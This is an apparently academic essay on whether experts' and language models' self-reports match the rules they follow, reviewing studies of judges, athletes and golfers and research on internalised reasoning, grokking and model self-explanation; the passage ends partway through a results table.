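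Ties to the area had the largest effect on bail. This agreed with rules promoted by the Vera Foundation and widely used in New York, under which people with little reason to stay in the area should post more bail. The district attorney's recommendation had the second-largest effect, with bail rising by about $220 for each extra $1,000 recommended. The defence attorney's recommendation made no reliable difference.

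Observers then sat in court while five of the same judges set bail in 106 real cases. Ebbesen and Konecni analysed these decisions with an equation of this form:

$$R = b_0 + \sum_i b_i X_i + e$$

$R$ is the bail, each $X_i$ is one piece of information about the case, each $b_i$ is the weight that information receives, $b_0$ is a constant and $e$ is the part of the bail that the equation doesn't explain. The analyst looks for the weights that best reproduce the judges' decisions. With four murder cases left out, five pieces of information accounted for 94.3% of the variation in bail. The district attorney's recommendation accounted for most of it. Once the equation included both attorneys' recommendations, ties to the area and criminal record explained no detectable further variation.

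In four of five types of crime, the district attorneys recommended more bail for people with strong or moderate ties than for people with weak ones. Ebbesen and Konecni concluded that the judges, by following these recommendations, did the opposite of what the Vera rules require. That conclusion is less certain than the rest, because three of the five types included only two or three defendants with weak ties.

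This is indirect evidence about self-reports, because nobody asked the judges to state a rule. The laboratory answers resemble counterfactual reports, since each judge said what he would do in a hypothetical case. Ebbesen and Konecni suspected that the judges wanted to appear unbiased to the college student who ran the survey. If so, a judge might have known that he usually went along with the district attorney.

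### Stated weights and estimated weights

Researchers can test self-reports more directly by asking experts how much weight they give each factor and comparing the answers with weights estimated from their decisions. For example, a judge might say that the prior record counts twice as much as the seriousness of the crime. If the estimates show that seriousness counts twice as much as the record, her statement is a poor guide to how she sentences people. The same method works on language models, whose inputs are much easier to vary.

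Konecni and Ebbesen (1982), in *Analysis of the Sentencing System*, tried several ways of finding out what judges consider when they sentence. They interviewed eight judges, sent out a questionnaire, had judges rate the importance of various factors, and ran three simulated sentencing tasks. Each method gave a different result. At most one of these results can be right, which is a reason to doubt the weights people say they give to different factors.

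Ebbesen and Konecni (1981) studied real decisions in *Process of Sentencing Adult Felons*, coding over 400 sentencing hearings and over 1,000 court files. The probation officer's recommendation appeared to determine the sentence almost by itself. The seriousness of the crime, the prior record and whether the offender was in jail or out on bail mattered mainly because they influenced the officer. What the attorneys said at the hearing seemed to have little effect.

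In *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, a later review of bail, sentencing and plea bargaining, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985) concluded that the policies decision makers believe they follow differ from the ones they actually follow. They added that the actual policies are often simple and involve only a few factors.

The estimated weights can make a judge's true account of her decisions look false. Suppose a judge reads the whole file, forms her own view from the prior record and the crime, and nearly always reaches the sentence that the probation officer recommended, because the officer reasons as she does. The equation will give the recommendation almost all the weight, although she decided by the record, as she claims, and would have passed the same sentences without the recommendation. To distinguish her from a judge who simply copies the recommendation, a researcher needs cases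 in which the recommendation and the record support different sentences. A researcher who only observes a court has to wait for such cases to occur.

If Ebbesen and Konecni are right, their findings support only half of the Dreyfus account. As the textbook prediction says, the official rule didn't guide the judges. But the judges seem to have replaced it with a cruder rule instead of moving from rules to recognition. "Set roughly what the district attorney asks for" is easy to state, and a beginner could follow it on the first day. In Quine's terms, the equation shows only that such a rule fits the decisions, so it can't exclude a rich judgement that produces the same results, though it removes the need to assume one.

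### Batters and catchers

Cricket provides a cleaner case. Coaches teach batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and Bermúdez notes that expert batters seem to believe they do. Eye-tracking shows that their eyes jump ahead to where they expect the ball to bounce. More skilled batters make this jump faster and spend less time looking at the ball. Like the instructor pilots whom Hubert Dreyfus described, these experts had learned the rule and still believed they followed it but no longer did, which is what the textbook prediction requires.

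People who catch a ball make a different kind of mistake. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied how people decide whether to run forwards or backwards. Catchers control how the angle of their gaze above the horizontal changes during the flight. Some school physics shows why this works. Suppose the ball starts at eye level, air resistance is negligible, and the catcher is already standing in the right place. If the flight lasts $T$ seconds and the ball has horizontal speed $u$, then after $t$ seconds its height above eye level is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the catcher is $u(T-t)$. The angle of gaze $\alpha$ therefore satisfies

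$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{u(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2u}$$

The tangent of the catcher's gaze angle grows steadily, so the gaze keeps rising until the catch, even while the ball is falling. If the ball is going to land in front of the catcher, the gaze rises and then drops.

Reed and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a ball, and most could not describe how their gaze would change. Many could not pick out the right description even just after making a catch, when they were unlikely to have forgotten. Some confidently chose descriptions that would guarantee a miss, such as "My eyes go up and then come down again". A catcher whose eyes did this would watch the ball land in front of him, though the description sounds sensible because the ball itself goes up and comes down.

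These mistakes look like the inferences Nisbett and Wilson described, with people working out what must have happened from what they know about balls. They don't come from a textbook, since hardly anyone learns to catch from rules about gaze. The textbook prediction therefore depends on its assumption that the expert once learned a rule. People who never learned one can still give a confident wrong answer based on common sense.

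The catchers are also a problem for the claim that experts have no rules to recover. They move their feet in response to the angle of their gaze, so they follow a rule in Quine's causal sense even though they can't state it.

### Describing a putt and then putting again

Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested whether describing a skill makes people worse at it. They had 80 golfers practise a putt until they holed three in a row. Half the golfers then spent five minutes describing what they remembered of their putting, and the others did an unrelated verbal task. Finally, everyone putted until they holed three in a row again. According to the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, the higher-skilled golfers who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts as equally experienced golfers who hadn't. Describing the putt did not have this effect on the less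 skilled golfers.

The pattern resembles the interference prediction, but the higher-skilled group were decent amateurs rather than experts, averaging 42.5 strokes over nine holes. The golfers also gave their descriptions between putts, and the prediction covers only what people do during a performance. A supporter could extend the prediction by supposing that the descriptions left the golfers thinking about rules when they resumed putting.

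Researchers in Paris then tried the same thing with 80 adults who had never played golf. Half began far from the hole and moved closer, so they missed about half of their 160 practice putts. Frequent misses encourage learners to test ideas about what they are doing wrong and so build up rules they can put into words. The others began 25 centimetres from the hole and moved back, holing 87% of their putts and picking up fewer such rules. Half of each group then wrote about their putting for three minutes, while the rest did word puzzles. Everyone finished with 40 putts from 125 centimetres.

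| Practice | Task before the final putts | Last practice block, holed out of 40 | Final block, holed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many misses | Word puzzles | 24.8 | 30.5 |
| Many misses | Describing the putts | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Few misses | Word puzzles | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Few misses | Describing the putts | 30.4 | 27.8 |

Learners who had missed often took their final putts from closer than their last practice putts, while the others took theirs from farther away, so each group needs comparing with its own puzzle-solvers. Among the learners who had missed often, the puzzle-solvers clearly improved when they moved closer, but those who had described their putting did not reliably improve. Among the others, describing made no reliable difference. The harm thus appeared in the learners who relied most on explicit rules. However, the researchers found no reliable difference when they directly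 compared the size of the harm across the two groups, so "harmed most" is tentative.

The finding that novices putted worse after writing about their putting doesn't fit the Dreyfus account well, since novices who already putt by rules should lose little by stating them. The researchers suggested that writing had distorted the learners' explicit knowledge, which then misled anyone still relying on it to putt. This would explain the novices' result, but it also predicts that golfers who no longer use explicit rules should be unaffected, and Flegal and Anderson's better golfers did worst. Either describing a skill harms performance in two different ways, or one of the results won't replicate.

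### Attending to the stroke

Experiments on attention during the putt test the interference prediction more directly. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, played a tone during the stroke. In one condition the golfers judged its pitch, and in another they judged whether it came nearer the start or the end of the part of the swing they were in. Experts putted least accurately when they had to think about the swing. Both tasks took up attention, so this result suggests that attending to the stroke itself made them less accurate.

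Toner and Moran, in *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, asked whether all attention to technique is equally harmful. Eighteen expert golfers with handicaps of six or lower took 20 putts in each of three conditions: putting normally, adjusting a flaw in their stroke, and paying attention to where the ball met the putter and reporting the spot after each putt. They scored worse than normal when reporting the spot. Adjusting the stroke made it less consistent but did not reliably lower their scores, and an earlier experiment with 14 golfers had given the same result.

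The experiment doesn't show that monitoring is more harmful than deliberate correction, because scores in the two conditions did not differ reliably. Arsal and colleagues suggest that correction was harmless because the golfers could choose what to attend to, but Toner and Moran report that they told each golfer which feature to change.

Toner and Moran could also check the golfers' reports of the impact spot against a motion-tracking system. Fourteen golfers were right on at least 16 of their 20 putts, and the other four on only five to ten. Most of these experts could therefore report a detail of their own stroke accurately when they attended to it, as Ericsson and Simon would expect. But attending to it made the golfers putt worse, so a report collected this way describes a slightly different performance from the golfer's normal one.

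### Unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have done less to test the prediction that experts report more accurately when a case is unfamiliar. Beilock, Wierenga and Carr came closest, by giving golfers an oddly weighted, S-shaped putter. Experienced golfers remembered little of their putts with an ordinary putter but described their putts with the strange one at length. They also putted less accurately with it when they had to do a word-search task at the same time. Both results suggest that the strange putter made them attend to the stroke again.

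Arsal and colleagues found a milder effect by moving the ball after every two putts. Skilled golfers voiced an average of 6.31 thoughts on the first putt from each spot and 5.64 on the second, while less skilled golfers showed no reliable difference. This fits the idea that experts think more when something is new, though putting from a new spot on a flat indoor green is well within a golfer's experience.

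Neither experiment checked whether the longer reports were more accurate. A golfer struggling with a bent putter might notice more of what guides her stroke, or she might produce more theories about it. Researchers could use Toner and Moran's method to test this, asking golfers where the ball met the face of an ordinary putter and of a bent one, then comparing both sets of answers with the recorded positions. The prediction would fail if the experts' answers were no more accurate with the bent putter.

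### Comparing different people

The Dreyfus brothers described what happens to one person over years of practice. Nearly all of these studies compare different people at a single time, and those people differ in more than skill. In Arsal and colleagues' experiment, the skilled golfers were all men and played about 12 hours a week, while the less skilled group included seven women and played about two hours. Practice may give golfers more thoughts about strategy, or people who like to think about strategy may practise more and become good, and either would produce the same averages.

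A handicap is also a rough measure of putting skill, because it reflects a player's whole game. In Arsal and colleagues' study, the skilled golfers holed 73% of putts from two metres and the less skilled golfers 47%, but the two groups holed the shorter putts about equally often. On the shorter putts, the researchers were therefore comparing reports from golfers who differed in handicap but performed about equally well.

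Comparing beginners with experts can't reveal five stages either. The results would look the same whether omissions increased gradually with practice or suddenly when a golfer stopped thinking about her hands. Beilock, Wierenga and Carr did train novices and then test them, and the Paris researchers controlled everything their learners had practised. But a beginner who has taken a few hundred putts in a laboratory still has far less experience than the skilled golfers in Arsal and colleagues' experiment, who had played for 11 years on average.

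A better study would ask the same golfers to explain the same putts every few months for years, while cameras recorded their eyes and clubs. It would also have to account for the effects of asking, because golfers who regularly explain their putting might get better at explaining it or, if Flegal and Anderson are right, putt worse.

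## Studies of training: whether models move from rules to skill

The four Dreyfus predictions concern people who began with rules and later stopped using them. If a language model never goes through that change, its inaccurate self-reports need a different explanation. Researchers can look for the change more directly in a model than in a person, because they can save copies of the model throughout its training and test each one.

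### Written reasoning that grows and then shrinks

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models by reinforcement learning on questions about code, school mathematics and common sense. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it did not directly favour long or short reasoning. At intervals, the researchers measured the length and correctness of the written reasoning, and how often the model answered correctly with and without it.

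At first the reasoning grew longer but the answers didn't improve. Then accuracy began to rise. The reasoning stopped growing around the time accuracy peaked, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. The trained models kept their accuracy even with the reasoning switched off.

Singh and colleagues compare this to the "four stages of competence", in which learners are first unskilled and unaware of it, then aware of it, then skilled with effort, and finally skilled without effort. Unlike the Dreyfus stages, these describe awareness and effort, not whether the learner still follows rules. Someone could reach the last stage by applying the beginner's rules very quickly without noticing. Feigenbaum thought experts do roughly this, and the Dreyfus brothers denied it.

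The reasoning became less correct as the answers became more correct, and this result bears most on self-reports. Reasoning counted as correct only if it contained no false statement and skipped no step. Suppose a question asks how many eggs are left from three boxes of twelve after five break. A model that writes "36 − 5 = 31" fails because it skipped the multiplication. A model that writes "3 × 12 = 40, so 31 are left" fails because its working is false, and that working doesn't lead to its answer. Only the first failure is an omission of the kind the Dreyfus brothers would expect. Singh and colleagues report the two kinds of failure together, but shorter reasoning is more likely to skip steps, so omissions may account for much of the decline.

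Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the reasoning is only a proxy for what happens inside the model. The reasoning might get shorter just because the model stops writing sentences that never contributed to its answers. The model's accuracy when it answers without written reasoning is better evidence, since it shows that the trained model no longer needs the text, but it doesn't show what the model does instead.

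The paper is also careless in ways that weaken its evidence. Its description of the experiment lists DeepSeek-distill-7B and Phi-4-13B among the models, while its results list DeepSeek-distill-23B and Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers trained for 100 iterations and tested the models every 50, which, taken literally, gives at most three measurements per run, very few for a curve with four phases. The main graph also pools different models and tasks. The rise and fall of reasoning is therefore plausible but needs a more careful replication.

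### Taking the written steps away

Singh and colleagues let the reasoning shrink by itself. Other researchers have deliberately removed it to produce internalisation, where a model learns to solve a task without the written steps it needed earlier. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea, comparing it to how people skip explicit reasoning once they have thoroughly internalised a concept.

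Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. To teach a model to multiply 12 by 34, they first trained it to write out the long multiplication, 48 + 360, before the answer, 408. They wrote all the numbers backwards, so the working was "8 4 + 0 6 3". They then deleted the first symbol of the working from the training examples and fine-tuned the model to produce the rest. They repeated this with the second symbol, and so on, until only the question and answer remained. In the real experiments, they removed eight tokens in each epoch, or pass through the training data.

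Multiplying two nine-digit numbers took 246 tokens of written steps. After training that gradually removed these steps, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million weights, got 99% of the problems right without writing any. The same model got none right when trained only on questions and answers.

The results were less impressive on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words:

| Model | Writes its steps | Steps gradually removed | Never trained on steps |
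|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Every model was less accurate without its steps, and Phi-3 did hardly better than if it had never seen any. The method was also fragile. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 made training fail on seven-digit multiplication, and of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point, only one succeeded.

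Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the steps all at once. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer each question several times by a slow method, kept the answers that came up consistently, threw away the working, and fine-tuned the model to give those answers directly. One task was to join the last letters of words, so "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". Before fine-tuning, the model was right 30% of the time when it answered directly and 44.5% when it rephrased the question first. After fine-tuning, it was right 98% of the time when it answered directly.

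The 98% score is far above what the slow method achieved, so the model must have learned something more about the task from the filtered answers than that method alone. The same approach failed on GSM8K, where the fine-tuned model scored about 7%, compared with 53% when the model wrote out its steps. Yu and colleagues describe their method as compiling deliberate reasoning into direct answers, but the fine-tuning data didn't include the reasoning, so the model could have learned any procedure that gives the same answers.

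In both studies the researchers chose to remove the steps, so their removal is no evidence that models naturally stop using rules as they gain skill. The relevant evidence for the Dreyfus account is what the model does once the steps are gone.

### What replaces the written steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a small network that had internalised four-digit multiplication by the gradual method. The network got every test problem right, while one of the same size trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% right.

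If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, the answer's digits depend on sums of products

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

plus whatever is carried from the column before. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which gives 4. The answer is 408.

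The first of the network's two layers, or rounds of computation, picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could read the running total for each column out of the activations quite accurately, which they could not do in the network that failed. When they gave a new network extra training to predict these running totals internally, it reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps.

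This looks more like Feigenbaum's compiled rules than like holistic discrimination, since the network still computes the partial products. But it seems to gather them column by column, whereas the training examples multiplied one whole number by each digit of the other, giving 48 and then 360. Describing the network as doing the long multiplication it learned from would therefore be right about the partial products but wrong about how they are combined. The evidence is weaker than a full intervention would provide, because reading a running total from the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. Bai and colleagues call their analysis partial.

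In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a larger departure from the original steps. One task was to keep a running total that starts again from zero whenever it reaches a set number, such as seven. Starting at 0 and adding 5, 4 and 6 gives totals of 5, 2 and 1. With up to 25 numbers to add, networks learned the task easily when they wrote every total and failed when they trained on final answers alone. Gradually removing the totals often worked, in some cases even in a network with one layer.

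A one-layer network can't update a total 25 times in succession, so it has to combine many numbers at once, as a person might add 5, 4 and 6 to get 15 and then subtract 14. Tsilivis and colleagues tested these shortcuts on numbers whose overall sum was unusual for the training data. Networks that wrote their totals did nearly as well as before, but internalised networks succeeded much less often. In two runs that the researchers traced, performance on unusual inputs fell as more steps disappeared.

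The suggested explanation is that a network adding two numbers at a time needs to handle only small sums. With the numbers 0 to 6, no such sum exceeds 12, but adding 25 of them at once can give 150, and random examples seldom come near 150. Tsilivis and colleagues compare their networks to drivers who no longer think about the pedals and make more mistakes when conditions change. The Dreyfus brothers expected an expert in unfamiliar conditions to go back to reasoning by rule. These networks still answered directly, because training had removed the steps they might have gone back to.

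Researchers also disagree about where a model carries out the steps it no longer writes. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning moved progressively into deeper layers in networks learning to tell whether a chosen set of digits contains an odd number of ones. Tsilivis and colleagues found that making a network wider helped more than adding layers, which suggests that their networks process the steps in parallel. The tasks and training schedules differ, so both findings may be right. Either way, an investigator can't assume that each step a model used to write has a counterpart in a particular layer.

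### From memorised cases to a general method

Some networks develop in the opposite direction. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small network that learns addition modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 70 + 60 gives 17 (130 − 113).

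The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but remained poor at the rest. After around 10,000 epochs its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then it had a method that nobody had taught it. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and checks which answer lies at the resulting angle. If one full turn stands for 113, then 70 is a turn of 223.0 degrees and 60 is a turn of 191.2. Together they make 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 degrees past a full turn, which is where 17 lies. The network scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

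$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

A single slow rotation, with $k=1$, would barely separate neighbouring answers, since 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998. The network instead combined five faster rotations, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Removing the five frequencies from the network's computation reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They then used the same technique on copies of the network saved during training. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network answered its training examples from memory, and removing the five frequencies did no harm. From then until about epoch 9,400, the rotation method was developing and removing the frequencies did more and more harm,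 although accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. In the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, made the memorised answers fade. The rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising the sums does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

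The network starts with particular cases and arrives at an abstract rule, like the learner the Dreyfus brothers' opponents described. But it uses the rotation rule rather than the textbook one, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The textbook rule predicts every answer correctly, but in Quine's terms it only fits the network's behavior, while the rotation rule guides it. The network outputs only numbers, so nobody can ask it which rule it used.

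*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains the change as a competition between the memorised solution and the general one, in which the more efficient solution wins under weight decay. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the general solution goes back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples. The survey also reports grokking beyond algorithmic tasks, and *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports it in other kinds of network, though only in a limited number of classification tasks. This evidence is too limited to assume that a large language model learns most of what it knows this way.

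### Rules or similar cases

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested whether a model does arithmetic by rule or by relying on similar sums. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to add numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained it on over 95% of the sums, leaving out only those in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60. The model did well near the edges of the missing block but failed in the middle. When the block was half as wide, so that every missing sum had close neighbours in the training data, the failures disappeared.

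Models that wrote out the steps still failed, but in different ways. One that had learned to add column by column could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, a step missing from its training examples. Someone who understood column addition wouldn't need to have seen that combination before.

Hu and colleagues did better by putting a short program for addition in the prompt and training the model to quote each line while carrying it out. After training on only 100 examples, with sums of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right. Most of the remaining errors came from getting a basic operation wrong, such as removing the last item from a list, rather than from choosing the wrong rule.

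The Dreyfus brothers describe expertise as reliance on similar cases, but these models relied on similar cases without having followed rules first. They also failed at sums near 50 + 50, which any competent adult can do. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test in the grokking experiment, leaving out part of the data kept the network well short of full accuracy on the missing sums. This is consistent with the result of Nanda and colleagues, whose random 30% covered every region of the table. A network may therefore find a general method only if its examples are spread widely enough.

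GPT-2, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Later work by Bai and colleagues supports the same conclusion for small networks, though. The network they trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. It learned the first and last digits, which depend on fewer digit products, but got stuck on the middle ones. A larger network did no better. The same small design succeeded when its training included the intermediate steps, which shows that it could support the full procedure and that learning the procedure depended on the training.

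Models seem to learn tasks in a fairly regular order during pre-training, but that order does not obviously run from rules to skill. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 simple tasks, using copies saved during training. The models learned to copy text first and to do multistep arithmetic late. They mostly learned tasks that combine two operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the individual operations. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

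Novice drivers also learn parts before wholes, such as how to use the pedals before how to drive through traffic. But Liu and colleagues measured when a model could do each task, not how it did it. A model might learn to produce "RUNNING" by applying two rules in turn or by recalling similar words, and its accuracy would rise either way. Liu and colleagues also stress that they built the links between tasks themselves and don't claim that models break the tasks down the same way.

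### How the training sets the order

Gradual internalisation comes closest to the Dreyfus sequence, since the model starts with explicit steps and ends with direct answers. The models that Singh and colleagues trained may have followed the same course without anyone removing their steps. Grokking reverses the sequence, as does Hu and colleagues' rule training, in which models that had relied on similar cases learned to quote a rule. The reversed order may undermine the comparison with human experts, depending on how much the Dreyfus account relies on the order of its stages.

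Neither order is inevitable. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, a network improves on old and new sums together, with no separate period of memorising. Tsilivis and colleagues found that they often didn't need to remove steps gradually. They trained networks on a mixture of examples that showed long, short or no working, along with a hint about how much to write, and many runs produced a network that could either write every step or answer at once. The Dreyfus brothers offered their stages as an account of how people generally acquire skill, but in these networks the sequence depends on the researchers' choices about data and training.

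A network trained on such a mixture could answer a problem directly and then write out a complete and correct procedure for it. The procedure would look like an explanation of the answer, even if the answer came from a shortcut that used none of those steps. This would match the pattern in the textbook prediction, but the network would never have passed from one stage to another.

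## Tests in which the experimenter knows the true rule

Golfers and judges acquire their skills before researchers study them, so nobody has an independent record of what guides them. With a language model, the experimenter can supply the rule. She gives the model examples that follow it, checks that the model's answers to new cases fit it, and then asks the model to state it. Pres and colleagues suggest using the same procedure for scientific discovery. A model would learn to predict the positions of planets and then propose a law. The law would lose a point for each of the model's predictions it failed to reproduce.

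The check on new cases matters because if a model never learned the rule, its failure to state the rule is not evidence about self-reports.

### Simple rules about strings of words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans ran an early test of this kind in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024). They wrote 29 types of rule, such as "contains the word W", "ends with the word W" and "contains a digit". A program used the rules to label strings of five words or digits as True or False. If the rule is "contains the word 'lizard'", then "pig dog 4 cat lizard" is True. In one prompt, the model saw labelled strings and had to label a new one. In a separate prompt, it saw labelled strings and had to identify the rule, either by choosing between two options or by stating it in its own words.

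Ordinary strings leave the rule ambiguous. If every example is in lower case, nobody can tell whether "DOG" counts as containing "dog". Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered the strings in 15 ways, for instance by misspelling "receive" as "recieve", replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato", or turning "paris" into "parisian". As in Kripke's quaddition example, rival rules give different answers in these cases. The researchers acknowledge that this method can miss a rule. A model might follow the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and no test would reveal it unless somebody thought to include the made-up word "zyrpluk".

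In the first experiment, models learned the rules in context from 64 labelled strings, half of them altered. The researchers picked the three types of rule that each model classified best and averaged its scores on those:

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
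| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Guessing would score 50% in every column except the last. We can conclude little from Curie's 1%, because it mislabelled a quarter of the altered strings and so had probably not learned the intended rules. GPT-3's failure is more informative, because it labelled nine in ten altered strings correctly but could not pick out the rule from two options. The scores overstate all three models' abilities because they cover only each model's best rules, which may differ between models.

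In the second experiment, Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, which raised the number of rule types for which it labelled over 90% of ordinary strings correctly from 5 to 20, out of 29. They took ten types it now labelled perfectly and trained it further on altered strings, until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for all ten. They then asked it to state 200 particular rules of these types in its own words, and it got none right.

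Training on correct explanations barely helped. The researchers trained the model to explain nine of the ten types of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It scored zero on seven of the ten, and above 15% on only one. Many of its answers named the right word but the wrong condition. When the rule was that the string ends with "sharp", the model wrote that the string contains "sharp" and a noun. Someone who believed this would still predict many of the labels correctly, so all-or-nothing scoring understates how useful the explanations are.

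Before the training on explanations, the fine-tuned model picked the correct multiple-choice option only 8% of the time for "does not start with the word W" and 17% of the time for "does not contain the word W". Random guessing would have been correct half the time, so the model favoured the wrong option. It may have preferred rules about words that are present to rules about words that are absent.

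Sherburn and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better partly because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, unlike the version of GPT-3 they used. They doubt that this is the only cause, because GPT-3 still failed after training on explanations. The experiments can't show whether instruction tuning made the difference, since GPT-4 also differs from the failing models in other ways, and nobody fine-tuned GPT-4 on the rules.

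These results don't show that a model can state a rule it finds in the prompt but not one that fine-tuning put in its weights, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 also had 32 labelled strings in its prompt. The researchers had found that 16 are enough for a person to work out any of the rules, so GPT-3 could have inferred the rule from the strings without drawing on how it labelled them itself. GPT-4 may have done this, in which case its 72% measures how well it describes data rather than itself.

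The results don't support the omission prediction either. GPT-3 stated fewer rules after fine-tuning had made it better at applying them, but the rules and prompts differed between the two experiments. Models that were better at labelling also tended to give better explanations. The researchers finished most of this work by June 2023, so the percentages come from models that are now several generations old.

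### Tendencies that the training never named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, or writing insecure code. The training data never described the behaviour. When the researchers asked about it in a new conversation, with no examples in the prompt, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, or their code as insecure.

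Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on other models. They trained models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word without using the word itself. The models described themselves accurately in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and, for the game, 66% of answers when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

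These scores are not comparable with Sherburn and colleagues' 0%, because the questions were easier. One was "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which needs a one-word answer and gives both possible answers. The models also only had to name a broad tendency, such as a tendency to take risks, which isn't enough to determine whether a model would take a 10% chance of a large prize.

The training method shows how little has to change inside a model to produce such a description. Bozoukov and colleagues left the existing weights $W$ of a layer alone and trained a very small addition to them:

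$$h = Wx + \alpha B(Ax)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. In the smallest version of the method, $A$ turns the input into a single number and $B$ is a fixed list of numbers, so training can push the layer's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Adding one constant list of numbers to the activations, without changing the weights, produced accurate self-descriptions about as often as this version did.

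A constant push towards risk could plausibly affect both the gambles a model takes and how it describes itself. Someone in a gloomy mood may turn down invitations and call himself unsociable without having counted the invitations. The model's self-description would be accurate because it has the same cause as the choices, and the model would not need to examine how it chooses. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that the link between insecure code and the description of it might come from pre-training text that already associates the two.

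Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the push that produced accurate answers about risk was unrelated to the one that did so for code. When they used either push and asked about the other tendency, only 10% to 22% of answers were accurate. So they found no general faculty of self-description that both kinds of training had activated.

### The weight given to a high ceiling

A common cause could easily make a model call itself a risk-taker. It is harder to see how it could produce an accurate list of numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with random and quite specific tastes. Macbeth was always choosing between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and the character preferred the option $o$ with the higher score:

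$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

In this formula, $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, and $\omega_i$ is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. Suppose only two attributes mattered, and Macbeth's weights were −40 for ceiling height and 80 for quiet. A condo scoring 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.3 for quiet would get −36 + 24 = −12. A second condo scoring 0.2 and 0.6 would get −8 + 48 = 40, so Macbeth would choose the second.

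Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights from those choices, much as Ebbesen and Konecni did with judges. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

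| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights intended by the researchers and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
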